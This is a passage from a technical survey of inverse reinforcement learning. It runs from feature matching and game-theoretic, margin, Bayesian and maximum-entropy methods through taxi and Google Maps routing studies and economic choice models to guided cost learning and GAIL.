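demonstrations, however many states there are. The bound is very cautious. With 15 features, $\gamma = 0.9$, 95 per cent confidence and an $\varepsilon$ of one tenth of the largest possible return, it asks for about 19,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, which also had 15 features, used one per driving style.

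### Five ways to drive

In that experiment, a simulated car travels along a three-lane highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. It can steer into any lane or leave the road on either side. Five features record its lateral position, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style, and a person then picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

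| Style | Expert's time in collision | Learner's time in collision | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 |
| Off-road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

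The last two drivers collided equally often, but the weights differ by a factor of more than ten. One driver was aiming at cars and the other failed to avoid them, and the learned weights reflect this even though the theory gives no guarantees about the weights. Other features matched less closely. The nasty expert spent 47 per cent of the time in the right lane, and the learner 58 per cent. The human selection also makes the results look better, and Abbeel and Ng had no true reward, so they could not measure how well the learner drove by the expert's standards.

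### A game between weights and policies

A learner that matches a bad driver's features drives badly. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, wanted a guarantee that the learner would do at least as well as the expert and possibly better. They set up a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One player picks the reward weights $w$ and the other picks a policy, or a mixture of policies $\psi$:

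$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \; w \cdot (\mu(\psi) - \mu_E), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The policy player tries to maximize the learner's margin over the expert, and the weight player tries to choose the reward that minimizes it. In a game of this kind, the value $v^*$ is the same whichever player moves first. For any fixed weights, the best policy does at least as well as the expert, so $v^*$ is never negative.

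The algorithm runs for $T$ rounds, starting from equal weights. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights and compares that policy's features with the expert's. It then shrinks every weight, but least for the features on which the policy did worst relative to the expert, so the next reward emphasizes those features more. It returns a mixture $\psi$ that chooses each of the $T$ policies with equal probability.

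The proof shows why the guarantee applies to the mixture. Ignoring errors in estimation and planning,

$$\min_w \, w \cdot (\mu(\psi) - \mu_E) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \cdot (\mu(\pi_t) - \mu_E) - \rho_T \;\ge\; v^* - \rho_T,$$

where $\rho_T$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(\log k)/T}$. The first inequality holds because this way of updating weights does almost as well, over the whole game, as the best fixed $w$ chosen in hindsight. The second holds because each $\pi_t$ is the best reply to $w_t$. Both inequalities concern averages over all the rounds, so they say nothing about the last policy on its own.

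In the commuter's case, the best policy for almost any weights is to always take the same road. When the learner takes the motorway, it queues for 6.4 minutes more than the commuter, so the weights shift towards avoiding queues until the back road becomes the better choice. On the back road, its journey is 0.6 minutes longer than the commuter's average, so the weights slowly shift back. The policy keeps switching, and each version is worse than the commuter on either queueing or journey time. Over many rounds, though, the learner chooses the back road about 80 per cent of the time, and this mixture matches the commuter on both. The weights stay near a penalty of 0.375 per minute in traffic, where the two roads tie, rather than the 0.55 that explained the commuter's choice frequencies.

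At least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee under the true reward, but identifying it requires knowing that reward or having a person inspect the candidates. The method needs on the order of $\log k$ rounds, compared with $k \log k$ for Abbeel and Ng's. Each round still requires solving a full planning problem, which later methods replace with small gradient steps.

The weights can't be negative, so the designer must define every feature such that more of it is better. The learner can use this knowledge to beat the expert. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, an expert who drove fast and ignored other cars had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while the game method had 0.5 at the same speed. Given a deliberately bad expert with 2.23 collisions per second, the game method learned to drive at medium speed without collisions.

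It produced the same figures with no expert, so in that case the good driving came from the designer's knowledge that collisions are bad. A designer who is unsure about a feature can include both the feature and its negative, but then $v^*$ is zero and the learner goes back to imitation. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) also uses partial knowledge of the reward to find policies that consistently beat the expert, in environments described by causal diagrams.

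### Margins for route planning

Abbeel and Ng match features within one environment, but a robot vehicle has to plan on maps it has never seen. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learn from example routes on several maps, each with its own start and goal, and look for one set of weights that makes a planner reproduce them all. In its simplest form, the method solves

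$$\min_{w,\,\zeta} \; \tfrac12 \|w\|^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \zeta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot f_i(y_i) + \zeta_i \;\ge\; \max_{y} \big[ w \cdot f_i(y) + L_i(y) \big].$$

Here $y_i$ is the teacher's route on map $i$, $f_i(y)$ is the feature total of a route $y$, and $L_i(y)$ measures how far $y$ departs from the teacher's route, for example by counting the cells on $y$ that the teacher never entered. The teacher's route must therefore score better than every other route by a margin that grows with the difference between them. The slack variables $\zeta_i$ allow violations, and $C$ sets the penalty for them.

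To solve this, the algorithm repeatedly runs a planner with $L_i$ added to the reward, which inflates the scores of wrong routes. It then shifts the weights towards the features of the teacher's route and away from those of the planner's route. Any fast planner will work, so the method can handle maps too large for a general-purpose solver.

In one test, Ratliff and colleagues gave the algorithm a single example route on a satellite image. The planner then followed the same preference in a separate region, keeping to roads if the example had followed the road and staying under trees if the example had done so. On a second map, a classifier trained to predict the teacher's next move was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time but still produced poor routes. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell later extended the approach in *Learning to search* (2009) and tested it over hundreds of kilometres of autonomous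 driving across rough country.

The weakness of a margin is that it requires every demonstrated choice to score clearly higher than the alternatives. In the commuter's five-day log, the back road must score at least 1 higher than the motorway on four days, and the motorway must score at least 1 higher than the back road on the fifth. No reward can satisfy both constraints, so the slack variables have to allow some violation. If we hold the weight on total minutes at −1 and ignore the $\|w\|^2$ term, the total slack is smallest when the back road scores exactly 1 higher, which gives $w = 0.5$.

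The answer is close to the earlier 0.55, but the method returns 0.5 whether the commuter takes the back road on 60 or 99 per cent of days. Squaring the slack, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, makes the answer depend on the frequencies, but the back road's advantage still can't exceed the margin of 1. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which uses driving data it calls "inherently noisy and imperfect", replaces the margin with a probability distribution over routes.

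### A distribution over rewards

Bayesian inference also allows for mistakes, and it doesn't have to settle on one reward. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a prior, which gives the probability of each reward before anyone has seen the expert. They then update it with a likelihood, the probability of the recorded actions if that reward were the true one. With the likelihood in the form that later work uses, the result, called the posterior, is

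$$P(R \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\exp\{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{\beta Q^*(s,a';R)\}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $Q^*$ is the ordinary optimal value under $R$, and $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\sigma$ in the soft-optimal formula.

Suppose the commuter's penalty $w$ is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, each equally likely beforehand, and $\beta = 1$. After the five-day log, the probabilities are about 4, 88 and 7 per cent. If the back road then closes, the commuter must choose between the motorway and a quiet 28-minute detour. The detour is better only if $w$ is above 0.6, so the motorway is the sensible recommendation, with a 7 per cent chance of being wrong. A single estimate of $w$ would give the same recommendation but would not reveal that risk, which might be high enough to justify asking the commuter.

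The prior can also encode background knowledge. A prior that favours rewards near zero suits problems where few states matter, and one with peaks at low and high values suits tasks with a goal. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case that returns the single most probable reward, given a Laplace prior (which corresponds to the $\lambda$ penalty) and a fully known optimal policy. They advise against relying on that reward because the posterior usually has several peaks.

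For most problems, no formula gives the posterior over rewards, so the PolicyWalk algorithm draws samples from it. It starts from a random reward and its optimal policy, then proposes a small change to the reward. If the current policy isn't optimal for the new reward, the algorithm updates it with a few steps of planning. It always accepts the new reward if its posterior probability is higher than the old one's. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. Over many steps, the algorithm visits each reward in proportion to that reward's posterior probability.

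A policy's return is linear in the reward, so an agent can find the best policy on average over the posterior by optimising the mean reward. But optimising the mean leaves out how uncertain the reward is, which matters if the agent wants to avoid bad outcomes or can choose which demonstration to request next.

More data can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, so their relative probability is the same in the posterior as in the prior. A posterior can therefore look precise because of the prior rather than the evidence.

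The practical obstacle was computation, since the standard approach solves a planning problem at every step, perhaps thousands of times, according to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning a distribution over optimal Q values. Computing a reward from Q values takes one subtraction, whereas computing Q values from a reward requires planning.

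They tested the method on 100 random grids of 64 cells, with five demonstrations of five steps each. Its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of states, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier fast method. The simulated experts chose actions by the rule the method assumes, but real people may not follow that rule. The method also learned from raw pixels in two Atari games, a first for the Bayesian approach. It scored 19.7 at Pong, compared with 20.0 for a strong method that learns a single estimate.

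Knowing the uncertainty was more useful for choosing demonstrations than for choosing a cautious policy. On the grids, optimising for the worst tenth of the posterior raised the learner's average return in that tenth only from 49.0 to 49.7, on a scale where 100 is optimal under the true reward, and lowered its return under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9. In a simulated lunar landing, however, a learner that used its uncertainty to decide where the expert should start the next demonstration clearly outperformed one that chose at random.

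## Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Matching the expert's feature totals doesn't determine how the learner should behave. Suppose three routes to work take 20, 25 and 30 minutes, and the expert's trips average 22 minutes. A learner can match that average by taking the 20-minute route on 80 per cent of days and the 30-minute route on the rest. It can also take the 20-minute route on 60 per cent of days and the 25-minute route on the rest. Infinitely many other mixtures give the same average.

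In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Brian Ziebart and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed choosing the mixture with the highest entropy. Entropy, $-\sum P \log P$, measures unpredictability. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The physicist Edwin Jaynes had argued in 1957 that if several distributions fit the known facts, the one with the highest entropy adds the fewest assumptions. Here, maximizing entropy gives the three routes probabilities of 68, 24 and 8 per cent. The 80–20 mixture also fits the average, but it implies that the driver never takes the 25-minute route, which nothing in the data supports.

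### How multipliers become reward weights

Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals of a route $\tau$, and $f_E$ the expert's average. The task is to maximise the entropy of $P$ while keeping the average of $f$ equal to $f_E$ and the probabilities summing to one. The standard technique gives each constraint a multiplier, which acts as a price for violating it:

$$-\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \;+\; \theta \cdot \Big(\sum_{\tau} P(\tau) f(\tau) - f_E\Big) \;+\; \eta\Big(\sum_{\tau} P(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

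Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f(\tau) + \eta = 0$, so

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp\{\theta \cdot f(\tau)\}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp\{\theta \cdot f(\tau')\}.$$

The multipliers enforce the match, but they also serve as reward weights, because $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$ is the route's total reward if each unit of feature $k$ is worth $\theta_k$. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. In the three-route example, $\theta$ is about −0.21 per minute.

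This distribution is also a cautious forecast. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty of $-\log P$ for the route the driver actually takes. Under the formula, that penalty is a constant plus a multiple of the route's minutes, so every pattern of driving that averages 22 minutes gives the same average penalty, about 0.81 a day. A forecaster who used the 80–20 mixture would receive an infinite penalty the first time the driver took the 25-minute route. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, prove more generally that, for decisions made in sequence, no other forecast has a smaller worst-case penalty.

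### The soft Bellman equations

A city has far too many routes to list, so the practical method works state by state. It looks for the policy whose actions have the highest discounted entropy among those with the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it in full for a task of $T$ steps. With the constraint priced as before, the objective is

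$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\theta \cdot \phi(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big] - \theta \cdot \mu_E.$$

For fixed $\theta$, this is an ordinary planning problem with reward $r_\theta = \theta \cdot \phi$ and a bonus of $-\log \pi$ for unlikely actions. The solution starts at the last step, where there is no future to consider. There the best policy maximises $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,[r_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)]$. The answer is to choose each action with probability proportional to $\exp r_\theta(s,a)$, and the maximum is $\log \sum_a \exp r_\theta(s,a)$. One step earlier the problem has the same form, except that each action's reward now includes the discounted value of the state it leads to. Repeating this back to the start gives

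$$Q_t(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a),$$

with $\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\}$. These are the soft Bellman equations, and the result is the soft-optimal policy from the first section with $\sigma = 1$. There it was an assumption about how people choose. Here it follows from matching features and maximising entropy.

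That leaves the weights. Let $g(\theta)$ be the value of $\mathcal{L}$ under the best policy for $\theta$. For any single policy, $\mathcal{L}$ is a linear function of $\theta$, and the maximum of many linear functions is convex. Minimising $g$ by small downhill steps therefore can't get stuck in a false minimum. A change in $\theta$ also changes the best policy, but that has no first-order effect on $g$, because the policy is already at its maximum. Only the direct effect remains:

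$$\nabla g(\theta) = \mu(\pi_\theta) - \mu_E, \qquad \text{so the update is} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\mu_E - \mu(\pi_\theta)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the expert shows more of a feature than the model does, its weight goes up.

Gleave and Toyer also show that $-g(\theta)$ is, up to a constant, the log-probability of the expert's actions under $\pi_\theta$, with later actions given less weight. Matching features is therefore equivalent to maximising likelihood, provided there are enough demonstrations for the recorded transitions to reflect the true dynamics. The likelihood form also allows the reward to be a neural network, whose gradients replace the features. In that case, neither the entropy argument nor the guarantee against false minima applies. Later methods use the likelihood form to train reward and policy in a single loop.

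### Backward pass, forward pass, gradient step

The algorithm repeats three steps, starting from any weights:

1. **Backward pass.** Compute $Q_t$, $V_t$ and $\pi_t$ for the current weights, from the last step to the first.
2. **Forward pass.** Start from the distribution of initial states, $D_0$, and push it through the policy and the dynamics with $D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s,a)$. The discounted feature totals along the way are $\mu(\pi_\theta)$.
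3. **Gradient step.** Add $\alpha(\mu_E - \mu(\pi_\theta))$ to the weights, and stop when the difference is close to zero.

A small example has two routes, of 20 and 30 minutes, with travel time in minutes as the only feature. The expert takes the shorter route on 8 trips out of 10, an average of 22 minutes. At a weight of 0, the model splits its trips evenly and averages 25 minutes, so the gradient is $22 - 25 = -3$. A step size of 0.05 moves the weight to −0.15. The model now takes the shorter route 82 per cent of the time and averages 21.8 minutes, slightly less than the expert, so the gradient is +0.18 and the next weight is −0.141. A third step moves it to −0.139.

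The ratio of the two probabilities must be 4, and the formula makes it $\exp(-10\theta)$, so the exact answer is $\theta = -\log(4)/10 \approx -0.139$ per minute. If the expert had taken the shorter route every time, no finite weight would fit, and the steps would push $\theta$ towards minus infinity. Implementations commonly prevent this by penalizing large weights.

*Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* (Millard and Baheri, 2026) includes such a penalty. Each robot in a fleet uses the method to fit a reward to its own demonstrations, and a server merges the rewards without seeing the trajectories.

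### Competition between whole routes

The Bayesian method in the previous section also made better actions exponentially more likely, but it scored an action by the best route that follows it, while the soft value adds up all the routes that follow. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. If each first road is scored by the best route that follows it, the two first roads tie, so the separate route gets 50 per cent of the trips and the other two get 25 per cent each. On the way back from B to A, the routes branch in different places, so the same three routes get different percentages.

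With soft values, the shared road has a value $\log 2$ higher because two routes continue from it. The model gives the shared road probability $2/3$, and each route has probability $1/3$ in both directions.

Counting routes also has a drawback. If a street splits for one block around a small park, the formula counts two routes, which together get twice the probability of an identical street with no park, even though a driver would probably regard them as one.

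### When outcomes are random

The derivation above counted only the randomness in the expert's actions. The entropy of a whole trajectory is larger when the world is random too:

$$\text{trajectory entropy} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]}_{\text{causal entropy}} + \;\text{entropy of the transitions}.$$

Suppose two roads are equally good, but one crosses a drawbridge that is up half the time, which makes no difference to the driver. Maximising trajectory entropy adds $\log 2$ to that road's score because of the bridge's randomness, so the model takes it on two trips out of three. Maximising causal entropy leaves out this randomness, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, calls the "bonus entropy" of the environment, so the model takes each road equally often.

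The 2008 paper's method for handling random outcomes had a related problem. It multiplied each path's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of the transitions along it, an approximation that assumed randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show how this fails, using an example from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100.

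Without discounting, the safe path has a weight of $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the lucky shortcut has half that, and the unlucky one has practically none. Under the formula, the agent therefore takes the shortcut a third of the time and nearly always succeeds, as though it could choose to be lucky. But the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, and a soft-optimal agent would almost never take it. An analyst who fits the formula to real drivers could mistake their caution for a preference for the longer road.

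Ziebart and colleagues fixed this in 2010 by requiring each action's probability to depend only on what has happened so far. A driver choosing a road doesn't know whether the bridge will be up, so the model can't use that information either. The soft Bellman equations then average $V_{t+1}$ over the possible next states, whereas the older formula in effect averaged its exponential, which gave lucky outcomes far too much weight. The two models are identical when every action has only one possible outcome, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. The causal version has since spread to other settings. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, applies it to very large populations in which each agent responds to the population as a whole.

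In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated helicopter. They recorded five 100-step flights from a hovering controller with noise added to its actions. No cost function made these flights optimal, and maximum margin planning learned a poor controller from them. The causal entropy model matches the demonstrator's average performance by design, even when the demonstrator is flawed. A noise-free controller that optimised the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost. This last result is guaranteed only when the costs are quadratic.

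### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The 2008 paper tested its method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Software split the records into about 13,000 trips, and the researchers dropped roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too circular. They fitted the model to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. To save time, the researchers limited the model to a fixed set of reasonably good routes for each trip.

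Given the start and end of a trip, each method predicted the route:

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Bayesian-style action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The first column gives the average overlap in distance. Rawat and Rust describe this result as predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths correctly, but only 53 per cent of trips matched by at least 90 per cent. Much of the overlap requires no learning, since predicting the fastest route gets 72 per cent. The entropy model's advantage is clearer in the probabilities it gave the drivers' recorded routes, which were about 2.9 times the action model's, on a geometric average.

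Because the model assigns probabilities to routes, it can also be used to infer a cab's destination from a partial trip. Bayes' rule combines the prior probability of each destination with how probable the trip so far would be if the cab were going there, so a cab heading west is unlikely to be going to a destination in the east.

### Google Maps

Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the preprint of the study mentioned in the first section, applied the same method to a network of 200 million states. Barnes and colleagues fitted rewards to 110 million trips and tested them on 10 million more. Each destination creates a different planning problem, so storing a separate policy for each would take an enormous table. The same reward for each road segment, however, works for every destination. Google can compute these rewards in advance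 and use an ordinary graph search to find the best route when a user asks for one.

Four approximations and shortcuts made the training feasible:

- **Separate regions.** The researchers divided the world into regions and learned a reward for each in parallel.
- **A smaller graph.** They merged segments that have only one way out, since there is no decision to model there, and split junctions with unusually many exits so that the data packed more tightly into memory. Together these changes made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on accuracy.
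- **A better starting point.** The usual backward pass begins with the destination alone, and information spreads outwards one segment per round. Starting instead from the reward of the best route from every point, which a standard search finds quickly, made training 16 per cent faster.
- **A short horizon for randomness.** The model treats the driver's next $H$ choices as soft-optimal and assumes the single best route after that. With $H = 0$ this is essentially maximum margin planning, with $H = 1$ it is the Bayesian action model, and with no limit it is maximum entropy. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than full maximum entropy.

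The short horizon also keeps the normaliser $Z$ from becoming infinite. In full maximum entropy, $Z$ sums over every possible route, including those that circle the block any number of times. If each extra segment doubles the number of routes, $Z$ is finite only when the reward per segment is below $-\log 2 \approx -0.69$. Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the training loss of full maximum entropy when rewards came close to zero.

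The final model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. The reported gains, 15.9 per cent for driving and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers such as mopeds, are relative increases in how often the recommended route exactly matches the one the traveller took. The comparison is with travel times plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from about 43 to 50 per cent of trips. The two-wheeler figure comes from a smaller set of test cities, where the researchers also compared different kinds of reward:

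| Reward | Driving: exact matches | Two-wheelers: exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned, linear in road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Learned, one weight per road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Learned, network plus segment weights | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Most of the improvement came from giving each road segment its own weight, and these weights make up nearly all of the 360 million parameters. The choice of algorithm mattered much less. With the same reward model, the short-horizon method beat the next-best inverse reinforcement learning method by only 0.4 per cent for driving and 0.2 per cent for two-wheelers. The study reports these differences as significant, but it uses a threshold of 0.122, which is looser than the customary 0.05.

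Some of those weights correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment because drivers kept using it. That correction helps recommend routes, but it isn't a preference that would carry over to a new road, and rewards learned in one region did worse in others. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, who presumably saw a suggested route, so their choices reflect Google's earlier advice as well as their own tastes.

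### The same model in economics

Economists had been fitting nearly the same model, called dynamic discrete choice, since Rust's study of bus engines. In this model, each action has a hidden bonus $\varepsilon(a)$ for the factors that only the decision-maker can see, and the decision-maker always picks the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. The choice probabilities are soft-optimal if the bonuses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail.

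Kang gives exact conditions for the two models to coincide: the hidden bonuses have mean zero and scale 1, and the entropy bonus has weight 1. The same reward then produces the same Q values, policy and distribution of recorded trajectories, so we couldn't tell from any number of trajectories which model is right. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), both models reduce to the multinomial logit, a standard model of one-off choices, if the future doesn't matter ($\gamma = 0$). The example with routes of 20 and 30 minutes is a logit of this kind.

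They are linked because, when a person picks action $a$, its hidden bonus averages $-\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$. For the commuter who takes the motorway one day in five, the hidden bonus averages 1.61 on motorway days and 0.22 on back-road days. The average over all days is 0.50, which is the entropy of an 80–20 split.

Rawat and Rust doubt that people value randomness for its own sake. They cite Matejka and McKay (2015), who derive the same formula for a one-off choice by someone for whom gathering information takes effort. Whether people choose this way is a separate question, but how we interpret the randomness affects how we should use the reward. An app that always recommends the back road is right if the commuter takes the motorway on some days by mistake, but wrong on those days if the commuter has unrecorded reasons for taking it.

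Under either interpretation, each new set of weights requires solving the planning problem again. Economists usually solve it with Newton's method, which needs few rounds but takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations in each. With 10,000 states, each round takes about a trillion operations, and the weights aren't updated until all the rounds are finished.

Hotz and Miller (1993) avoid most of this work when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They estimate the choice probabilities from the data by counting how often people take each action in each state. Those probabilities and the dynamics determine the expected future total of every feature after each action, whatever the weights are. With $K$ features, computing these totals means solving $K + 1$ systems of linear equations once. Finding the weights is then little harder than fitting an ordinary logit.

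This makes the weights less precise, because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into them. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) reduce the errors by using the fitted weights to update the probabilities and then fitting again. If this process converges, it gives the same estimate as the full nested search. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner loop, works with neural-network rewards and runs up to a thousand times faster.

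Rust could count choices in each state because many buses passed through the same few mileage ranges. But a robot that learns from camera images may never see the same state twice, and nobody can write down the probabilities of its next image.

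## Adversarial methods: training a discriminator as the reward

A robot that can't plan exactly can still try a movement and record what happens. Guided cost learning, GAIL and AIRL, published in 2016 and 2017, replace exact planning with such trials. They train a policy and a reward together, changing each a little at a time.

### Guided cost learning

In the maximum entropy model, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is $\exp\{R(\tau)\}/Z$, where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward. Scoring the demonstrations under a candidate reward is easy, but $Z$ is a sum over every possible trajectory. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated it from $M$ trajectories that the robot tried out. If $q(\tau)$ is the probability of trying $\tau$, then

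$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\{R(\tau_j)\}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the fact that the robot tries some trajectories more often than others.

The estimate can be very poor if $q$ is badly chosen. Take the three routes from the last section, which have probabilities of 68, 24 and 8 per cent under the model. Suppose the sampler takes the best route on 1 per cent of its trips and splits the rest evenly between the other two. About 60 per cent of 50-trip batches will then miss the best route, and their estimate of $Z$ will be about a third of the true value. A batch that includes it once will overestimate $Z$ by nearly 70 per cent.

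The ideal $q$ is proportional to $\exp\{R(\tau)\}$, because this makes every term in the sum equal. A soft-optimal policy for the current reward produces this distribution when outcomes are not random, so Finn and colleagues train a policy on the current reward and use its trials to estimate $Z$. In each round, the robot runs its policy a few times (five, in the simulations) and adds these trials to a pool. The method then adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations more probable and improves the policy slightly. Limiting how much the policy can change in each round keeps it from fitting a bad early reward too closely.

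They also had to add the demonstrations to the pool of samples. Without them, the reward for demonstrated trajectories can rise without raising the estimate of $Z$, so the apparent likelihood can grow without limit, as it frequently did in their experiments with small batches.

The reward was a neural network that took the robot's raw state as input, with no hand-chosen features. To limit overfitting, one penalty discouraged rewards that change abruptly over time, and another encouraged the reward to rise steadily during a demonstration.

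The researchers tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, giving 25 to 30 demonstrations per task by moving its arm by hand. The robot learned to place a plate in a dish rack and succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts, compared with 0 per cent for an earlier method that doesn't adapt its samples. When the robot was trained with a reward the researchers had written themselves, it moved so roughly that it cracked a plate.

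In a harder task, pouring almonds into a cup at a new position, the policy trained alongside the reward succeeded 85 per cent of the time. A new policy trained on the finished reward succeeded only 34 per cent of the time, because the learned reward was accurate only near the trajectories the robot had tried. Finn and colleagues note that one can still keep the original policy and discard the reward. That is useful for this task, but it gives up the main advantage of inferring a reward.

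### GAIL: matching the expert's occupancy measure

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted only the policy. They asked what policy results if one infers a reward by maximum causal entropy and then runs reinforcement learning on it, and whether there is a direct way to get it. The two steps together solve a game over the imitation gap:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r} \; J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi) - H(\pi) - \psi(r).$$

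Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's causal entropy and $\psi$ is a convex penalty on the reward. One player chooses the reward to widen the gap, and the other chooses the policy to narrow it.

Expected return is the sum of $d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so we can treat the second player as choosing an occupancy measure. The achievable occupancy measures form a convex set, and the expression is convex in $d_\pi$ and concave in $r$. It follows that the order of play doesn't matter. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward at the equilibrium, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy. If we work out the inner maximum over rewards, what remains is

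$$\min_{\pi} \; \psi^*(d_{\pi_E} - d_\pi) - H(\pi), \qquad \psi^*(x) = \max_r \Big\{ \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) - \psi(r) \Big\}.$$

The function $\psi^*$ measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the expert's, so inferring a reward and then optimising it amounts to matching occupancy measures. The reward values act as multipliers, like $\theta$ in the last section, but with one for each state-action pair instead of one for each feature. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) uses the same equivalence to study imitating several agents at once.

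The penalty $\psi$ determines the method. With no penalty, the learner must match the expert exactly, so when demonstrations are limited it cannot take any state-action pair missing from them. Restricting the reward to weighted sums of features gives the methods of Abbeel and Ng or of Syed and Schapire, depending on the limits on the weights.

GAIL allows any positive reward, but charges a penalty of $r - \log(1 - e^{-r})$, averaged over the expert's data. The penalty is smallest at $r = \log 2$ and grows without limit as $r$ approaches zero. Substituting $D = 1 - e^{-r}$ turns the game into

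$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on entropy. The inner problem is now the standard one of training a classifier to distinguish expert data from the learner's data. This classifier is the discriminator, and $D(s,a)$ is the probability it gives to the pair having come from the expert. Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, but *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes the objective this way round. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has the same structure: one network produces fake images, for instance, while another learns to tell them from real ones.

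For a single state-action pair, the best discriminator maximises $d_{\pi_E} \log D + d_\pi \log(1 - D)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

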